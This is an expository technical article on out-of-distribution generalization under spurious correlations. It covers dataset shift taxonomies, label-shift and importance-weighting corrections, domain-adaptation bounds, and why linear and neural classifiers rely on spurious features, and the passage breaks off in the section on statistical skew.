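# Out-of-distribution generalization under spurious correlations, from dataset shift to learned agents

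## Dataset shift, environments and spurious correlations

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Models often fail at this because they rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that help prediction in the training data but not elsewhere.

In supervised learning a model receives an input $x$, such as a photograph, and predicts a target $y$, such as the name of the animal in it. The joint distribution $p(x, y)$ gives the probability of every pairing of input and target. It covers both how often each kind of input occurs and how the target depends on the input, since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far the output of a predictor $f$ lies from the true target, and the risk of $f$ is its expected loss:

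$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

We cannot compute the risk exactly because we have only a sample from $p$. Ordinary training therefore uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. ERM is sound when the training examples are independent draws from the same $p$ that will generate the data in use. Arjovsky (2021) notes in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that, under this condition and with no further knowledge of $p$, no method does better in the limit of unlimited data.

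Dataset shift occurs when this condition fails and the joint distribution of inputs and targets differs between training and use. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, point out that textbook methods assume the two distributions are identical. Amos Storkey opens their volume with three cases where this assumption is doubtful. A camera company wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras. A country wants to copy another country's measure against underage drinking. A consultancy sells intrusion-detection software trained on four-year-old network data. The name of a shift and its remedy depend on which part of $p(x, y)$ changes.

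Standard evaluation tends to hide the problem, because researchers usually shuffle their examples before dividing them into training and test sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), which proposed the training method of that name, gives the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions. Shuffling gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers, but also discarded information about what stays constant from one writer to the next.

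### Cows, camels and environments

The field's stock example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, on photographs of cows. Clarifai returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Arjovsky and colleagues built on this with a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on these photographs misclassifies cows on sandy beaches because it could make its training error small with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

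Suppose the photographs come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on pasture, and in the other, 90% do. Each country is an environment, a source or condition of data with its own distribution $p_e(x, y)$. A hospital, a camera or a year can also be an environment. The animal's shape is a core feature, because its relation to the label holds in every country. The background is a spurious feature. If camels stand on sand at the same rates as cows stand on grass, the color rule is right 80% of the time in one country, 90% in the other and 85% on an equal mixture. In a third country, where only 10% of the animals stand on their usual ground, it is right 10% of the time. The change from 80% to 90% in the training data is a sign that the background is unreliable, but pooling the photographs removes that sign.

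Arjovsky acknowledges that in this example shape predicts the label perfectly and background does not, so with unlimited data, plain risk minimization in either country would favor shape. The failure requires limited data and a model flexible enough to fit them in many ways, as is usual with neural networks.

Beery and colleagues also measured the effect under tighter control, using images from fixed cameras triggered by passing animals (camera traps). They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest so that the species stayed the same while the scene changed. A classifier trained at ten of the locations had an error of 19% on new images from those locations and 41% on images from locations it had never seen. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at unseen locations, which leaves some doubt about how much of the gap is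 due to background.

A newer dataset, CounterAnimal, raises the same doubt. It divides animal photographs by whether the background is usual for the species. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a significant drop in accuracy on the unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass, for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Yet *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that the gap remains after masking removes the background. A drop in accuracy in a new environment is therefore evidence of a shift, but does not identify the feature responsible.

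### The worst case over a chosen set

A predictor has a separate risk $R_e(f)$ in each environment. To judge it by one number, Arjovsky and colleagues take the highest. This is the OOD risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments of interest, including ones absent from training. Averaging risk over environments would be less pessimistic than taking the maximum, but it requires a probability for every possible environment. Arjovsky doubts that people can often specify these probabilities, and adds that the resulting integrals would often be intractable. With the maximum, however, if one environment is noisier than the rest, its risk dominates, and two predictors that tie there count as equal even when one is worse in an easier environment.

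How much depends on $\mathcal{E}$ is easiest to see in a small example from the thesis, with three variables:

$$x_1 = \text{noise}, \qquad y = x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \beta y + \text{noise}$$

Each noise term is an independent Gaussian with variance 1, and only $\beta$ changes between environments. Suppose the training environments have $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. Predicting $y$ by $x_2/15$ gives a mean squared error of about 0.23 in both, while predicting it by $x_1$ gives 1. At $\beta = -200$, the error of $x_2/15$ rises to about 411, while the error of $x_1$ remains 1. The predictor $x_2/15$ is therefore much better than $x_1$ if $\mathcal{E}$ contains only values of $\beta$ between 10 and 20, but if $\mathcal{E}$ contains every real $\beta$, any linear predictor that gives weight to $x_2$ has unbounded OOD risk, and $x_1$ alone is the best choice.

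The training data cannot determine $\mathcal{E}$, so someone has to choose it. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) criticize researchers for rarely specifying which distributions they want a model to generalize to. For example, a "natural" shift could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold in one but not the other.

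*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) states that in linear classification, every deterministic algorithm fails if $\mathcal{E}$ contains all environments, even when the invariant features cleanly separate the classes in training. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that unlabeled data from the target distribution are not enough, even if the learner may assume that $p(y \mid x)$ never changes. The learner also needs the training and target input distributions to be similar, and some single classifier in its hypothesis class must have low error on both.

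Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a more general result. Given infinitely many possible inputs and any three different yes-or-no rules for labeling them, each input gets the same label from at least two of the rules. There are only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training set consists of a million of those inputs, the learner receives identical data whichever rule of the pair is true, so its output is wrong for at least one of them. Neither a smaller class of rules nor a larger training set helps. The theorem sets a strict standard by requiring the learner to recover the rule exactly, but Yang and colleagues find that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the need for an assumption linking unseen inputs to seen ones.

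Philosophers know this difficulty as the problem of induction. In *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of the 2009 volume on dataset shift, Corfield makes the connection using a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things first observed before time $t$ if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed before $t$ is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after $t$. Goodman called extending a regularity to new cases "projection", and asked why "green" should be projected and "grue" should not.

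Corfield's answer is background knowledge. Nothing in mineralogy or optics connects an emerald's color with when someone first sees it. Similarly, a traveler who sees an unknown animal suckling its young will infer at once that it has a mammal's anatomy. But if the first twenty specimens all have a bald patch, the traveler will suspect a local skin disease before concluding that baldness is typical of the species. He adds that people are more willing to trust a correlation in settings unlike those where it was observed when they believe the inputs cause the output.

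### What "spurious" means

The word "spurious" also has its origin in causation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable influences both quantities. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase influences both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness therefore correlate, and one can be used to predict the other, although neither causes the other. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which uses the word in this sense, proves that such correlations can improve in-distribution performance.

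Machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Arjovsky and colleagues use a criterion of stability, under which a correlation is spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found the causal definition in only 12 (4%). The term referred to correlations that do not generalize to unseen data in 126 papers (44%), that are irrelevant to the task in 104 (36%), that are harmful in 80 (28%), and that a human would not use in 53 (18%). Some papers used it in more than one of these senses. All four can apply to a single case, such as a pneumonia-detection model that learned to use the metal token technicians place at the corner of a chest X-ray. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals.

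The causal and stability meanings of "spurious" differ when the label causes the feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that researchers now apply the word to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. Such a feature may be an effect of the label, in which case the correlation is causal and therefore not spurious. They call these features "environmental" instead. The variable $x_2$ above is one example. Its correlation with $y$ is causal, but it still misleads a predictor when $\beta$ changes sign.

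"Undesired" is an even looser term, and research on language shows where it is misleading. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a sentence that contradicts another. Researchers have called both spurious, but the paper distinguishes them by two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. "Spielberg" scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a reader needs it to decide the label but also needs other information. Removing features like "not" from a model's internal representations significantly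 hurt its performance.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) partly reconciles the causal and stability meanings of spuriousness. In his toy model of restaurant reviews, reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi, and the probability of praise given pizza is $(1 + \alpha)/2$. "Pizza" therefore predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" would not change the sentence's sentiment. Among other reviewers, $\alpha$ could easily be negative. "Delicious" predicts praise through its meaning, which seldom changes. If a shift usually disturbs only a few of the mechanisms behind the data, non-causal correlations are therefore less likely to last. But both words correlate with the label, and the correlations alone do not show which one to trust. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge.

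From here on, we use "spurious" in the stability sense, relative to a stated set of environments. A spurious feature predicts the target in training through a relation that does not hold in the environments of interest, while a core feature's relation to the target holds in all of them. By this definition, $x_2$ is spurious when $\beta$ can take any value, even though $y$ causes $x_2$. The tides are a core feature for predicting moonlight wherever the moon governs both. The word "not" is spurious when used alone to predict the label, but its combination with the rest of the sentence is core.

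### Representations, policies and trajectories

A neural network first uses a representation $\Phi$ to turn the raw input into internal features, then uses a final layer $w$ to turn those features into the output, so that $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. For the animal photographs, $\Phi$ might produce one number for the shape of the back and another for the greenness of the scene. The final layer can give greenness zero weight, so a representation can contain a feature that the prediction does not depend on.

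An agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situations it faces next. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Often the policy must rely on an observation of the state, such as a camera image, because the agent has no access to the state itself. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

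A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that results when the agent follows its policy. Leaving the rewards aside, its probability is a product:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, with a charger in cell 5. The states are the cells, and the actions are left and right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, and reaching the charger earns a reward of 1. From cell 3, a policy of always going right produces the path 3, 4, 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A policy of choosing left or right with equal probability at each step produces the same path with probability (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.20. The distribution of the data differs between the two policies even though the corridor is the same, because the probability of a path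 depends on how likely the policy is to choose each action.

For an agent, an environment is one such MDP together with its observations, such as a single building. If the wall behind the charger is blue in every training building, a policy that heads for blue earns as much reward in training as one that heads for the charger. Blue becomes a spurious feature once $\mathcal{E}$ includes a building where that wall is a different color.

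## Types of dataset shift and correction by reweighting

The joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and most corrections for dataset shift assume that one of these factors has stayed the same. In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey distinguishes six types of shift.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed | A smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the cancer risk of a given habit |
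| Prior probability shift, or label shift | $p(y)$, while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed | Spam becomes a smaller share of all mail |
| Sample selection bias | Any factor, because the chance of entering the training set depends on $y$ | A street survey about mobility misses people who rarely walk |
| Imbalanced data | $p(y)$, by design | A bank discards most records of repaid loans so that defaults make up half the training set |
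| Domain shift | The way of measuring $x$, and so $p(x)$ and often $p(y \mid x)$ | A second camera renders the same scene darker |
| Source component shift | The mix of hidden sources, and so possibly both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | A retailer starts buying the same product from different factories |

Which factor stays fixed depends largely on whether $x$ causes $y$ or $y$ causes $x$. Smoking causes cancer, so a ban changes how many people smoke a pack a day but not the cancer risk of doing so, and a model of $p(y \mid x)$ remains correct. With spam, the label causes the features, since the sender's purpose determines the words. If spam becomes rarer, spam messages look the same as before, but a message containing the word "prize" is now less likely to be spam. A model of $p(y \mid x)$ that used to work well can therefore fail when $p(y)$ changes.

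For domain shift, Storkey assumes there is a quantity $x_0$, such as the light from a scene, whose relation to the target is stable. The model receives only $x = f(x_0)$, and $f$ changes. If $f$ differs between two cameras, one remedy is to adjust one camera's brightness curve until its pixel values have the same distribution as the other's. In the simplest form of source component shift, $p(x, y) = \sum_s p(s)\,p(x, y \mid s)$, where $s$ is the hidden source and only $p(s)$ changes.

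Researchers have used these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that most definitions of covariate shift keep $p(y \mid x)$ fixed but that one requires it to change. They propose reserving "covariate shift" for problems where the inputs cause the label, and "prior probability shift" for problems where the label causes the inputs. They also define concept shift, which Storkey's list lacks, as a change in the relation between inputs and label. If the inputs cause the label, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays fixed. If the label causes the inputs, $p(x \mid y)$ changes while $p(y)$ stays fixed. They treat selection bias as a cause of shift, not a type of it. Selection that depends only on $x$ can produce covariate shift, selection that depends only on $y$ can produce prior probability shift, and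 selection that depends on both can produce any of the three.

### Correcting for new label proportions

Label shift is easy to correct when the new proportions are known. Bayes' rule gives $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p_{\text{train}}(y)$, so dividing by the old proportion of each label and multiplying by the new one yields

$$p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

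Suppose a spam filter was trained on mail that was 50% spam, and spam then falls to 10%. If the filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.80, reweighting gives 0.80 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.16 for spam and 0.20 × 0.90/0.50 = 0.36 for legitimate mail. Dividing each by their sum gives a corrected spam probability of 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 should now let the message through.

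If the new proportions are unknown, we can estimate them from unlabeled mail. Suppose "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages. If 5.8% of the new mail contains it, the share of spam must be 10%, because 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2% = 5.8%. Storkey's Bayesian version starts with a prior over the possible proportions, updates it on the unlabeled test inputs and averages the resulting predictions.

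The same formula corrects for the deliberate balancing of a dataset, where the engineer knows both sets of proportions. Storkey observes that practitioners often skip this correction, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier appears to do better. Skipping it may be reasonable if missing a loan default costs far more than a false alarm. But the tradeoff between the two errors then depends on how much data was discarded to balance the dataset, and may not match their actual costs.

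### The importance weight

Under covariate shift we want the risk on test inputs but have labels only for training inputs. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ turns one into the other:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \iint \ell(f(x), y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx\,dy = \iint \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx\,dy$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight $w(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Training minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. If 80% of the patients in a training set are under 60, but only 20% of the patients at the clinic that will use the model are, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each older patient a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. These weights are correct only if each age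 group is otherwise alike in both places. Under label shift, the weight is $p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$. For an agent, a similar ratio can apply to whole trajectories.

Weighting does not always help. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed that its value depends on whether the model class is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters reproduces the true $p(y \mid x)$. In an example by Kanamori and Shimodaira in the Quiñonero-Candela volume, the true relation is a curve, $y = -x + x^3$ plus noise, but the model is a straight line. Training inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and test inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With unlimited data, ordinary least squares on the training inputs gives a line with slope 0.5, while the best line for the test inputs has slope −0.73. Weighted least squares recovers the second line from the training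 data by giving little weight to points far from the test inputs.

A cubic model would not need the weights. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why for models that output probabilities. The true $p(y \mid x)$ minimizes the expected negative log-likelihood at every $x$. If the model class contains it, the same parameters are therefore optimal regardless of how often each $x$ occurs, and weights can only add noise to the estimate.

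*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) strengthened this result. Shimodaira had compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of it, and only in the limit of unlimited data. The 2023 paper proved that for a broad range of well-specified parametric models, no algorithm has a better worst-case error on finite samples than ordinary maximum likelihood, up to a constant factor. The excess loss on the test distribution shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/n$, where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions. These matrices measure how precisely the parameters can be estimated from each distribution's data. The trace is large when test predictions depend on parameters that the training data barely constrain.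 When the model is misspecified, weighted likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases.

How useful weighting remains is a matter of judgment. Storkey considers its benefit mainly computational, because it lets a simple model fit well near the test inputs, while fitting well everywhere would require a richer model. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that today's large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. But they also cite a proof that unweighted training can be suboptimal for nonparametric kernel methods, so a model's flexibility does not guarantee that weighting is unnecessary.

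### What weighting requires

Estimating importance weights requires either unlabeled test inputs or outside knowledge of $p_{\text{test}}(x)$. One way to use unlabeled test inputs is to pool them with an equal number of training inputs and train a classifier to predict which set each input came from. An input that the classifier assigns to the test set with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Shai Ben-David warns in the 2009 volume that, without some restriction on the possible distributions, no finite sample is enough to estimate the weights reliably.

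The training distribution must also cover every input that can occur in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where a lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved. If applicants of some kind had a 10% chance of approval, the lender can give each approved one a weight of ten. But if a fixed rule rejected everyone below some income, their chance of approval was zero, so the data include none of them and the weight would require division by zero.

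Even correct weights increase variance. In the clinic example, 800 of the 1,000 training patients have a weight of 0.25 and the other 200 have a weight of 4. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, gives about 308, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 308 patients. Kanamori and Shimodaira therefore recommend milder weights when data are limited, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

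Some of this variance comes from inputs that are irrelevant to the label. If patients' telephone area codes also differ between the two places, the weights must reflect that difference even though area codes are unrelated to disease. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, address this by first using the labels to learn a representation $\Phi(x)$ and then computing the weights from it. If the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, the rate at which the error bound shrinks depends on the number of dimensions in the representation rather than the much larger number of raw inputs. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants over six datasets. But if the representation loses predictive information, $p(y \mid \Phi(x))$ may differ between training and test even though $p(y \mid x)$ does not, in which case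 the weights no longer correct the shift.

### Weights in networks that fit the training data

Weights change a model by changing how much each error counts in training, but neural networks often make no errors on their training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton therefore tested whether weights still affect these networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

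The likely explanation comes from linear classifiers. Once a linear classifier separates the training classes, gradient descent can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up the parameters. The direction of the parameters then converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest points. Giving a point an integer weight is equivalent to including copies of it, which does not move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the weights lose their effect in this way and extends the analysis to nonlinear networks under additional assumptions.

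Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the shape of the loss. For a correctly classified point with a large margin $z$, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 2.3, which becomes negligible as margins grow without limit. If the loss falls like $1/z$ instead, a point with a weight of 10 needs ten times the margin to reach the same loss, so the weight continues to matter. For a model with two clusters of very unequal size, they proved that this kind of loss can bring test error toward zero where the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. The best weight was close to the cube of the imbalance ratio, far more than the standard importance weight. In their neural network experiments,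 the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

Some remedies are simpler. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty because its strength then determines how much the example weights matter, and nobody knows how to set it for that purpose. Discarding examples from one class also changed the network's predictions. Stopping training early works too, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183, whereas weighted training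 learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, and weighting equalizes these times without changing the final solution.

The fading can also take longer than people usually train. Byrd and Lipton saw it fully in BERT, a language model that people typically fine-tune for three or four passes over the training data, only after more than 100 passes.

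### Matching features across domains

Domain adaptation uses labeled data from one domain, the source, to learn to predict in another, the target. When the target has no labels, one common approach is to learn a representation $\Phi$ instead of reweighting the examples. The network learns $\Phi$ so that $\Phi(x)$ predicts the source labels and has nearly the same distribution in both domains. For example, one can train a second network to predict the domain from $\Phi(x)$, while adjusting $\Phi$ until those predictions are no better than chance.

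The theoretical case for matching rests on an error bound, which Ben-David presents in the Quiñonero-Candela volume. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, with error rates as the risks,

$$R_{\text{test}}(h) \le R_{\text{train}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on test inputs and how often it disagrees on training inputs. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. On test data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $D$ higher on test data than on training data, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

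Unlabeled samples suffice to estimate $D$ if $\mathcal{H}$ is not too complex, and matching makes it small. But $\lambda$ depends on the target labels. Ben-David gives an example in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and their labels depend on their hundredth decimal digit. All training inputs have label 1 and all test inputs have label 0. Classifiers that only compare the input with a threshold cannot separate the two sets, so $D$ is effectively 0. A classifier that always predicts 1 fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies every test input, even though $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ is 1.

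Matching the distributions of $\Phi(x)$ can itself make $\lambda$ large when label proportions differ. Suppose that half the training mail is spam but only 10% of the test mail is, and that $\Phi(x)$ has exactly the same distribution in both. Any classifier built on $\Phi$ must then flag the same share of mail in both. A classifier that is perfect in training flags half the mail, so at least 40% of the test mail is legitimate mail that it flags as spam. More generally, the training and test error rates of any classifier built on $\Phi$ must add up to at least 0.4.

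Spurious features can also satisfy the matching criterion. Suppose there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground in training but only 10% do in the target country. Half of the photographs show grass in both datasets, so a representation that contains only the background matches perfectly. But a classifier using that representation can learn only the color rule, which fails in the target country. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, identify spurious correlations and scarce target data as two common conditions under which existing adaptation methods struggle. Their method estimates the relation between features and labels separately in several sources, then trains for the worst mixture of these relations within a set range.

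### Where spurious correlations fit

Reversing the correlation between background and label can produce either a covariate shift or a change in $p(y \mid x)$, depending on how well the core feature determines the label.

Suppose first that the animal's shape is always clear. A photograph of a cow on sand is then labeled "cow" in every country, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the same everywhere and only the frequency of each kind of photograph changes. For the purpose of weighting, this is a covariate shift, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues would not call it that if the label causes the inputs. Cows on sand make up 5% of the training photographs and 45% of those in the target country, so their weight is 9, while cows on grass get a weight of 1/9. With these weights, the background rule is right on only 10% of the weighted training data, as in the target country, so training no longer favors it.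 The correction fails if the training set contains no cows on sand. A large network that fits every training photograph may also lose the benefit of the weights as training continues.

Now suppose that the photographs are blurred, so that the apparent shape matches the true animal only 80% of the time, independently of the background. A photograph that appears to show a cow on grass really shows a cow with probability

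$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97$$

in training. In the target country, where 10% replaces 90%, the probability for the same photograph is $0.08/0.26$, or about 0.31. Here $p(y \mid x)$ itself has changed. In the terms of Moreno-Torres and colleagues this is a concept shift if the label causes the features, since $p(x \mid y)$ changes while $p(y)$ does not. In Storkey's terms it is a source component shift, from mostly animals on usual ground to mostly animals on unusual ground. The earlier example with $x_2 = \beta y + \text{noise}$ is similar, because $x_1$ determines $y$ only up to noise and the best use of $x_2$ depends on $\beta$.

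Weighting by $p(x)$ cannot fix this, because it changes how much each kind of photograph counts but not how the labels are distributed within each kind. Of the photographs that appear to show a cow on grass, 97% are still labeled "cow". When shape and background disagree, the training label usually matches the background, so a flexible model always predicts the label that matches the background, with or without the weights. Its accuracy in the target country is then 10%, while predicting from apparent shape alone would give 80%. Weights that depend on both the label and the background would correct the proportions, but choosing them requires knowing which feature is spurious and how its relation to the label will change.

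## Why training relies on spurious features, and what the representation keeps

Networks rely on the background even when no animal is blurred and shape alone would give perfect predictions. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause by making the task as easy as possible. In their tasks, the core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label.

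"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" identifies two properties of the training data, which it calls geometric skew and statistical skew, that make a linear classifier use the spurious feature even on easy-to-learn tasks. It also proves that the classifier does not rely on the spurious feature in these tasks when both skews are absent.

### The geometric skew

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The core feature $x_c$ describes the animal's shape, and the spurious feature $x_s$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. In the majority of photographs $x_s = y$, and in the minority $x_s = -y$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and its margin on an example is $y(w_c x_c + w_s x_s)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by the norm $\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2}$,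 that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Suppose first that every shape is equally clear, so that $x_c = y$. The majority then requires $w_c + w_s \ge 1$, and the minority requires $w_c - w_s \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The classifier gives the background no weight even if the minority is one photograph in a million, so a strong correlation alone does not explain the failure.

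Now suppose that the majority, being large, includes a few animals with hard-to-recognize shapes, for which $x_c = 0.2y$, while the handful of minority animals are all clear. The constraints become

$$0.2\,w_c + w_s \ge 1, \qquad w_c - w_s \ge 1$$

Using shape alone would require $w_c = 5$. The smallest weights are instead $w_c = 5/3$ and $w_s = 2/3$, with a norm of about 1.8. This classifier gets every training photograph right, but it gives a hard-to-recognize cow on sand a score of $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$ and so predicts "camel".

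The general version depends on how large the weights must be to fit a dataset by the core features alone. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this norm on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it grows with the number of training examples. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. If $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$ is the norm needed to fit only the minority and $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ the norm needed to fit everything, then, leaving out small correction terms,

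$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert} - 1$$

In the example, these norms are 1 and 5. As the minority shrinks toward zero, the lower bound rises toward 1. Changing the background then lowers an example's margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. When the two norms are nearly equal, the upper bound forces $w_s$ toward 0.

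The same pattern appeared on real images. The researchers trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, adding a two-valued feature that correlated with the label. As the training correlation rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy fell steadily on test data with the correlation reversed. They also describe a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on photographs of cats and dogs, most of them bluish and the rest greenish. Color had no correlation with the label, yet accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when all the test images were greenish. They traced this drop to a hard-to-see correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels.

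### The statistical skew

When the shapes are all equally clear, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent can take an impractically long time to reach it. Suppose 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground and the loss on each example is $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Training starts with both weights at zero, where every photograph has the same influence. The shape weight initially grows at a rate of 1, since shape always agrees with the label, and the background weight grows at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

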